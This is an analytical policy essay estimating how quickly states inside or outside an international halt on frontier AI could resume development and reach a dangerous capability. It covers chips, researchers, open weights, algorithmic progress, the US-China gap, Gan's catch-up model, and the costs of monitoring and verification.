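### Researchers

Adding researchers shortens only the research stage, but that is the longest stage for a state with plenty of chips. It takes years to train an expert and perhaps months to recruit one, so a government in a hurry would compete for existing experts.

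Top AI researchers do move between countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the top fifth who worked in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Part of the change came from Chinese graduates who stayed at home. This group is also much larger than the few hundred people whom MIRI considers critical to frontier work, and writing a good conference paper is a different skill from running a training project with 100,000 chips. A government could therefore hire many excellent scientists and still lack experience in running such a project.

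A state with few chips could compensate with more researchers if they can make progress without more experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper that uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With their basic model, they find that researchers and computing are substitutes. With a second model, which accounts for the extra computing needed to test ideas at the frontier as frontier models grow, they find that the two are complements, so each is of little use without the other.

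The difference is very large for a covert project. Suppose the pace of research rises with the square root of the product of chips and researchers, which is compatible with Gan's rule. A project with a quarter of the chips could then keep up by employing four times as many people. But if chips and researchers were strict complements and chips were scarcer, the project would work at a quarter of the speed however many people it hired.

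Four companies over a decade provide too little data to choose between the two models. The same uncertainty applies to AI systems that do research, so METR's findings at Anthropic may not carry over to a project that is short of chips.

### Weights

A state can acquire model weights faster than any other input, and the weights of many good models are already public. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

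Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch AI's four months by that factor would give nearly eight. According to the post, some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve a degraded version. Six to eight months seems a fair estimate, and it matches the one in the September proposal.

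Open weights save little training time for a state that already has many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8×10^24 FLOP. A state with 100,000 H100s could do that much computing in 40 hours. With 1,000 H100s it would take more than five months, so the weights are far more useful to a state with few chips. For a state with many chips, they mainly save the research that went into making such a good model with so little computing.

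A model's weights don't include the training data, the code or the records of failed experiments, and a larger model or one with a different design usually has to be trained from scratch. A state that copied today's best model would therefore start with the same model as its developer but would still have to build the next one itself.

A state would also need chips to run the copy. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights, which fill 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. Holding them takes six H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model uses 22 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), with about two operations per weight. At a tenth of its full speed, one H100 could produce about 2,300 tokens a second. Running 30,000 agents, as many as Anthropic had at work in August, at 100 tokens a second each would take about 1,300 H100s. A model that used ten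 times as many weights per token would need about 13,000. A state with 100,000 H100s could spare that many, but a state with 1,000 could run only about 2,300 agents on the larger model and would have no chips left for their experiments.

Distillation gives a follower some of a stronger model's ability without access to its weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a smaller model, with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by large-scale trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved only 47%. So copying a stronger model worked better than repeating the process that had produced it. But R1 itself solved 79.8%, so the copy was still weaker, and a state trying to surpass every existing model would have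 no stronger model to copy.

Weights can also leak or be stolen. Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but its weights were circulating online about a week later. Open models trail companies' released models by six to eight months, so stealing a company's best unreleased model would gain more time than that. If the stolen model had already reached the endpoint, breakout time could fall to almost nothing. Otherwise, the theft would save some research but none of the final training run.

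### Methods

Better methods reduce the compute needed for both experiments and training runs, and a state can learn a published method by reading about it. Estimates of how fast methods improve differ greatly, mainly because they measure different things.

The best-known estimate is that the computing needed to train a model to predict text equally well falls about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the total gain over nine years at about 20,000-fold, which is almost exactly threefold a year. This covers the main training run and leaves out later steps such as teaching a model to reason.

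*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, combines many tests into one score and estimates that the computing needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year. The estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, so it is closer to what matters for a dangerous capability.

Aaron Scher of MIRI has estimated that the computing a later developer needs to match a capability level someone else has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. He calls this catch-up progress. The later developer may use published methods and distillation, and knows from the start that the goal is possible.

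To see how much the choice matters, suppose the project with 10,000 H100s, which needs four years for the example run, gets one year of improvement before it starts.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | Training time after one year of gains |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | Computing needed to predict text equally well | 16 months |
| About 6 times | Computing needed for the same combined test score | 8 months |
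| 16 to 60 times | Computing a follower needs to match a level already reached | 3 months to 24 days |

Published estimates range more widely for this input than for any other. The highest figures should not be used to estimate how soon a state could reach a capability that nobody has, because they apply only until a follower reaches the leader's level. Beyond that level, the estimate should use a figure closer to the first two.

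Epoch AI's data on individual models show how catch-up estimates become so large. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 less than seven months later, using about 1/86 of the training compute. But GPT-5 had beaten Grok 4 within a month using less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute, which suggests that Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

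A comparison of similar runs gives a much lower rate. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 and its V3.2 of December used about the same amount of computing, and V3.2 scored 4.3 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues equate 6.5 points with a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, which implies that efficiency grew three- to fourfold a year. The two scores' margins of error overlap, so this single pair gives only limited support to the lower estimates.

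### Whether a small project gets the same gains

Even threefold a year may be too high for a project with few chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the improved parts of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to do equally well. All the changes they tested were worth less than tenfold together. They estimated from other research that the remaining improvements were also worth less than tenfold, so the total for small models was under 100-fold.

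Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help more in larger runs. The most important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that required more computing. They also found that a change in how developers divide computing between a larger model and more data matters more in larger runs. Extended to the computing used in 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

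Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far beyond their largest model, which had 29 million weights, about one eight-thousandth as many as Qwen3-235B. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also disagrees with them about the transformer, crediting it with only about a fifth of the total gain. On the other hand, they cite an argument by Whitfill that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high. That correction alone would lower the average gain over those eleven years from about 2.5 times a year to two.

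If they are right, much of the apparently steady progress over time came from growth in computing, which was about fourfold a year for notable models. Methods would then improve more slowly for a project with a fixed stock of chips. In an extreme case, where 88% of a threefold yearly gain (again on a logarithmic scale) depended on growing computing, such a project would gain only about 14% a year. After a year of improvement, its four-year run would still take three and a half years, instead of the 16 months it would take with the full threefold gain.

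This is good evidence against a fast breakout by a university laboratory or a state with a few hundred chips. It is weaker evidence about a covert project on the scale of Plan A's, because that project would miss only the gains that appear in runs larger than those of mid-2025. It could also miss a good idea that looks useless in small experiments if it can run only a few large ones.

### Changing one input at a time

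In the earlier example, research takes two years, builders need 12 months of that time to prepare the site, and the 145-day training run follows, for a total of about 29 months. A state that halted close to the endpoint might need only six months of research, so the table also includes that case. Each row changes one input and leaves out the time needed to make the finished model usable.

| What changes | Training | Total with 24 months of research | Total with 6 months of research |
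|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 days | 29 months | 17 months |
| Half the chips | 289 days | 34 months | 22 months |
| Threefold gain in efficiency | 48 days | 26 months | 14 months |
| Site ready in 4 months | 145 days | 29 months | 11 months |
| Research twice as fast | 145 days | 17 months | 17 months |
| Weights of the dangerous model in hand | None | Up to 12 months | Up to 12 months |

Having a model's weights shortens breakout time most when the model already reaches the endpoint, because the state then needs only somewhere to run it, which it may already have. If the model falls short of the endpoint, the state would still need a training run of up to 145 days.

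Faster research saves a year in the first case and nothing in the second, where the unfinished site is causing the delay. Having the site ready sooner saves a year in the second case and nothing in the first. A threefold gain in efficiency saves about three months in both. An input's effect depends on whether it shortens the stage that is delaying the others, so looking only at its average effect is misleading.

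Halving the chips delays the project more than the table suggests, because it also slows experiments. By Gan's rule, half the computing would stretch 24 months of research to 34, and the whole project to 43. Of the 15 added months, ten come from slower research and five from slower training. Limits on chips may therefore work mainly by slowing research. But much of that effect disappears if researchers can easily substitute for computing, as in Whitfill and Wu's basic model.

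The length of the research stage changes the estimate most in these examples, and it is also the input with the least evidence behind it.

The final table applies the same run to three kinds of state, which have 1 million, 10,000 and 1,000 H100s.

| State | Time for the run | Input that binds | What would shorten its breakout most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in chips | 14 days | Methods, and the researchers who find them | Faster research, by AI or by experienced recruits |
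| Rich in researchers | 4 years | Chips | More chips, or methods that work well without them |
| Neither | 40 years | Chips, then researchers | Weights that already have the dangerous capability |

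## States inside a halt and states outside it: time to catch up and time to respond

A state that joins a halt on frontier AI development may have a shorter breakout time than a state outside it, because the participating state keeps most of what it needs to resume development.

Suppose several states halt when a dangerous system is six months of research away. One of them, which still has 100,000 H100s, then withdraws openly. The remaining research and the 145-day training run from the earlier examples take it about 11 months. A state outside the halt starts from the best open-weight model, which is about seven months behind the frontier, so it has 13 months of research to do. If it works at the leaders' pace and builds a data centre in the meantime, it finishes training after about 18 months. If its research is half as fast, it takes about 31 months.

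| | Halting state | Outsider with few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Installed and doing permitted work | Has to buy them, perhaps from members of the halt |
| Site and power | Ready | Has to build |
| Researchers | Experienced with large training runs | Few with that experience |
| Weights | Its last permitted model, unless it deleted it | The best open-weight model |
| Methods | Published and unpublished | Published |
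| Who is watching | Inspectors at declared sites | Foreign governments and satellite analysts |

If the halting state's stock of chips grows during the halt, as it would under Plan A, its advantage over states outside the halt grows too. An agreement that dismantled chips and deleted models would reduce that advantage.

China would be a very unusual outsider, because it has its own chipmaker and several companies close to the frontier. It is also the follower that analysts have measured best.

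### How far China is behind the United States

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Newer estimates mostly fall within that range. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, since it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were private. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that another index, from Artificial Analysis, shows a steady gap, whereas CAISI found a widening one.

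The UK's AI Security Institute measured a smaller gap on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The latest figures are from late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI report that puts the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article also estimates that the gap could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have improved their defences against distillation.

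Stanford University's 2026 AI Index contradicts all of these. It describes the gap as "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But the 2.7% lead is a difference in scores, and even a small one can take months to close.

Seven or eight months is a fair estimate of the gap between released models. The gap could be larger or smaller if it included both countries' unreleased models, which a halt would also freeze. The same number of months also represents more progress when the leader speeds up. If American models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR found at Anthropic, a seven-month gap represents as much progress as 13 months did at the old pace.

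### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

If the United States halted alone, China might take more than seven months to catch up. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both numbers are the group's judgement.

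Gan's working paper explains how the catch-up time can be so much longer than the raw lead. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, G, so

follower's speed = a + δG

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. If the gap at the halt is G₀, then after t months it is

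G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting G(t) to zero gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, the raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's speed, or G₀/(a + δG₀).

Suppose the gap equals six months of the leader's progress, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. In the first month the follower makes one month's worth of progress, about 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Once the gap has fallen to three months, diffusion adds only 0.4 a month, and near the end it adds almost nothing. Closing the first half of the gap takes just under four months, and closing the second half takes just over eight. With u at about 3.9, the formula gives a total of ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months.

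Gan took the assumption of 12 months from the AI Futures Project, then chose the amount of diffusion to fit it. For a six-month raw lead to last a year in the model, diffusion has to supply about 80% of the follower's progress. That share would have to be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured it directly.

The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead depends only on u. If diffusion does supply 80% of China's progress, catching up takes twice as long as the raw lead, so Epoch AI's average gap of seven months would mean 14 months of catching up. The smallest gap it has recorded would mean eight months and the largest 28.

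A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the example, the follower can never overtake a leader that keeps moving at a fifth of its old pace or faster, because the follower's own research is no faster than that. But the gap still shrinks, and at half its old pace the leader would end up about 2.2 months' worth of progress ahead. If it then halted completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12.

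### How a pause uses up the time

Gan's main result concerns a pause that both countries join. The gap between them stays fixed while they comply, but the number of chips keeps growing. In the calibration, computing power doubles every six months, so the follower's own research would double in speed with each year of the pause. A follower that began to cheat later would therefore need less time to catch up.

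This already follows from the simple formula. Doubling a halves u, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 8.2. Doubling a again reduces it to about 5.1. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as models improve, gives a catch-up time of 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

Catch-up time equals the follower's breakout time only if the leader halted at the dangerous endpoint. In the calibration, the leader halts with an Automated Coder, and the final milestone is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once the follower passes the halted leader, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be. The table gives the time each country would need if it broke out and the other never responded. The third column is calculated from Gan's equations.

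| When the breakout starts | Follower reaches the leader's frozen level | Follower reaches the final milestone | Leader reaches the final milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 48 months | 18 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 37 months | 11 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 27 months | 6.5 months |

On these figures, the leading state in a halt could reach the final milestone in well under half the time the follower would need. Two years of pause cut the leader's breakout time by nearly two thirds. Monitoring only the follower would therefore miss the state that could break out faster.

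The shrinking times depend on the growth in computing. If an agreement also froze the number of chips, the times would stop shrinking in this model, although better methods would still shorten breakout in practice. In the model, the follower's secret programme can also grow as fast as its total computing. Inspectors who could account for nearly all new chips would prevent that.

Rivals with similar resources have much less time. A follower that learns nothing from the leader catches up in

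(1/γ) · ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL))·e^(−γd) / κ]

where L is its lag in months, d is the number of months since the pause began, and κ is its research capacity compared with the leader's. The growth rate γ is 0.058 a month, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower six months behind with equal computing needs 4.4 months at the start of the pause and only 1.2 after two years. With half the leader's computing it needs six months at the start, with a tenth about 11, and with a hundredth about 24. (By Gan's rule, a tenth of the computing gives 32% of the research capacity.)

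The calibration may make the follower too weak to represent China. It sets the follower's own research at 13% of the leader's speed, which is what 1.7% of the leader's computing would allow. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing at about tenfold, which would make China's own research 32% as fast as America's. In Gan's variants where the follower's own research is 27% and 42% as fast as the leader's, catching up takes 9.1 and 7.6 months. If Chinese companies use their chips as well as American ones do, the United States would have eight or nine months rather than a year.

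The leader can gain time by slowing either diffusion or the follower's own research. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the 12-month catch-up time, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. This doesn't show that protecting secrets works better than restricting chips, because halving growth doesn't reduce the capacity the follower starts with. In the simple formula, halving either diffusion or the follower's own research speed adds a little over four months. Even with no diffusion, the calibrated follower would catch up in about 20 months.

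The United States has recently tried both approaches. The limits on renting chips slow China's own research, while better defences against distillation reduce diffusion. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that the Chinese company Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It is too early to tell how many months these measures will add.

### The test a halt has to pass

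A halted leader keeps its lead only if

time to detect the breakout + time to respond < catch-up time

Gan adds that the leader is also safe if the pause is due to end before the follower can catch up. Since catch-up time shrinks, a standard that is adequate on the first day can fail later. Suppose the follower starts cheating one year into a two-year pause and inspectors find out ten months later. Detection at ten months would meet a one-year standard like the one behind the Iran deal, but the follower would already have caught up at 8.6 months.

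Detection involves judging evidence as well as finding it. A 1989 US assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Judging whether cheating matters could be slow for AI, because a suspicious training run may not produce a model that changes anything.

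### How long detection might take

Nobody has measured how quickly inspectors would detect a breakout from an AI halt, because no agreement to halt exists. The detection time in Gan's model is an assumption.

Past evaluations give a rough idea of how long evaluators need to judge what they find. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its results on 1 May, but this was a finished model that anyone could download. Fast evaluations can also be less precise. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, CAISI's preliminary estimate of its cyber capability rested on a single benchmark with 41 tasks and had an unusually wide margin of error. METR took about 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's research with the company's cooperation, and a government suspected of cheating would probably cooperate less.

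Suppose inspectors need one month to notice a breakout and 11 weeks to assess it, and the other government needs one month to restart its own programme, about four and a half months in total. That response time would pass the test against Gan's calibrated follower even after a two-year pause, with just over a month to spare, but would fail on the first day against a follower with equal computing power.

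Inspectors could catch a large training run at a declared data centre much faster if they could see how its owner used the chips, since such a run passes MIRI's cap within hours. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with the same access as an employee could check how a company uses its computing, and that the US government could arrange this for American companies with little preparation. A foreign government has far more ways to resist an audit than a company does, so the group wants more robust monitoring hardware for an international agreement. Without that hardware, each country might at first have to switch off most of its AI chips.

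IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This would be worthwhile even with no agreement in sight, because governments that want a halt within months could not wait years for monitoring equipment to be developed.

States outside the halt have not agreed to inspections. Other governments could watch them build data centres and could test the models they release, but might not learn what an unreleased model can do. This matters less for a state that has to build its first large site, because construction gives months of warning before training starts. It matters more for a country like China, which already has large data centres and could improve its models without building anything new.

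### What a notice period does to the response

Finke based the four months' notice on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that members of the halt would be free to resume by the time an outsider could start training. The proposal assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict such a build-up. If they tracked chips well, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. Four months could be too long under a cap as low as MIRI's, because an outsider would need only a small data centre to match the limit and could build one faster than a frontier site.

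The notice period protects members from each other's sudden exit, but it also delays their response to anyone else. If members had to wait four months before restarting, a follower with Gan's initial catch-up time of 12 months would leave them eight months to detect and assess the breakout. After a two-year pause, they would have less than two months. If the follower had equal computing power, they would have less than two weeks even at the start of the pause.

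One solution is to keep the four months for ordinary withdrawals and let members restart at once when inspectors confirm a violation. Members would have to agree quickly on what counts as confirmation, and past treaties suggest they might not. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawing state must name the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea withdrew, and Finke notes that the United Nations still doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

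### Ways to respond

Restarting development is the response a leading state can most easily carry out alone. In Gan's calibration, a leader that restarts in time needs to devote only about 0.9% of its computing to capability research to stay ahead of the follower, as long as both countries' computing grows equally fast. A threat to restart is therefore quite believable from a state that has kept its data centres and staff, but much weaker from one that has dismantled them.

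But restarting to protect the leader's position ends the halt. In Gan's scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 27% if both countries first pause for a year and do safety research. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's guess that a full-speed race by one country carries a 75% risk, so they illustrate the stakes in that scenario rather than predict what would happen.

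Finke notes that the usual responses to a broken treaty are sanctions or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. Neither is likely to work quickly against a major power. China and the United States can both veto Security Council resolutions, and sanctions do not slow a training run on chips that a state already has. Sanctions are more useful against a state outside the agreement that still has to import its chips. Finke expects that great powers in an agreement would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

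Some proposals would let members stop each other's AI development directly. In one that Finke describes, members collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any member can halt development by withholding its key. This could cut the response time at declared sites to almost nothing. But it would also let one government disable another's AI services during an unrelated dispute, which is a good reason to doubt that either superpower would accept it soon. Finke assumes no such system exists.

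Sabotage, or the destruction of data centres, is the most dangerous response. It could lengthen a breakout by a year or more if the state had to rebuild, whereas restarting does nothing to slow the other side. Plan A would permit such attacks if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project considers this provision more important for an international pause than for an American one, because more unused computing power would build up. Without prior agreement, an attack on another country's data centres could start a war. Any attack would also come too late if the state had already trained the model and copied the weights elsewhere.

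The best response therefore differs between a halting state and an outsider. Governments can delay an outsider with few chips by refusing to sell it more, and they have a year or longer to see whether this works. A halting state that breaks out already has its chips, so the others would have to respond within a few months by restarting their own AI development, using shared controls or attacking.

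### How much monitoring governments would pay for

Gan also uses a game to ask whether two governments would pay for enough monitoring to make a pause hold. They first agree on a level of monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. If inspectors catch one of them in time, the other can restart. The payoffs are the same for both.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| I advance secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
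| We both pause | 2.5 |
| We both race | 1.0 |
| I pause while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These numbers come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and control over the outcome is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one wins. If both pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10% and pausing subtracts 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the risk is 40% and development subtracts 0.8, so each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

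A government that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught in time, so it does better to comply once its chance of being caught reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be very good to deter cheating. If the response window is 12 months, inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find a breakout could still deter it.

A shorter window requires more frequent findings, which cost more. Each government gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and will pay no more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, 1.5 covers enough monitoring to deter cheating only if the response window is at least 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of pause. From then on, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost the governments more than they gain from the agreement.

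The date changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot hold at all |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

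Judging by Gan's catch-up times, the pause could hold only until about month four if the governments had to wait Finke's four months before restarting. The game also assumes that the leader's own breakout always leaves the follower 12 months to respond. If that response time shrank as computing grew, the pause could hold only until month 12.4.

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented, so month 18.9 is not a sound basis for planning a treaty. The game does show that governments may abandon a pause because monitoring has become too expensive, even when neither has cheated and the gap between them has not changed.

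Monitoring in this game can also deter a government from cheating even when it probably wouldn't stop one that tried. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheats succeeds 68% of the time. The agreement works only because a 32% chance of losing the benefits of the pause is enough to deter a calculating government. If leaders value victory more than Gan assumes, or doubt that inspectors will notice, they may cheat, and the monitoring will probably fail to stop them.

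Cutting the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At Gan's prices, this would cost each government 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even if both governments spent as much as they were willing to, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. Governments that regard a single successful breakout as a disaster would need far cheaper monitoring than the example assumes.

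The threat to restart can also fail. When Gan replaces the game's milder risks with the scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than race. Restarting becomes worthwhile only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.

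A successful breakout in the game means the follower overtakes the leader's frozen level, which may not be decisive. Suppose the follower starts cheating on the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end. The follower catches up after 12 months, and by month 36 it has covered about a fifth of the distance to the final milestone on Gan's index. The leader then restarts with 64 times its original computing power and reaches the milestone first, at month 39.6, having covered in 3.6 months a distance that would have taken 18 before the pause. The follower's two-year lead would matter only if it could use its better models to gain some lasting advantage before the leader reached the milestone.
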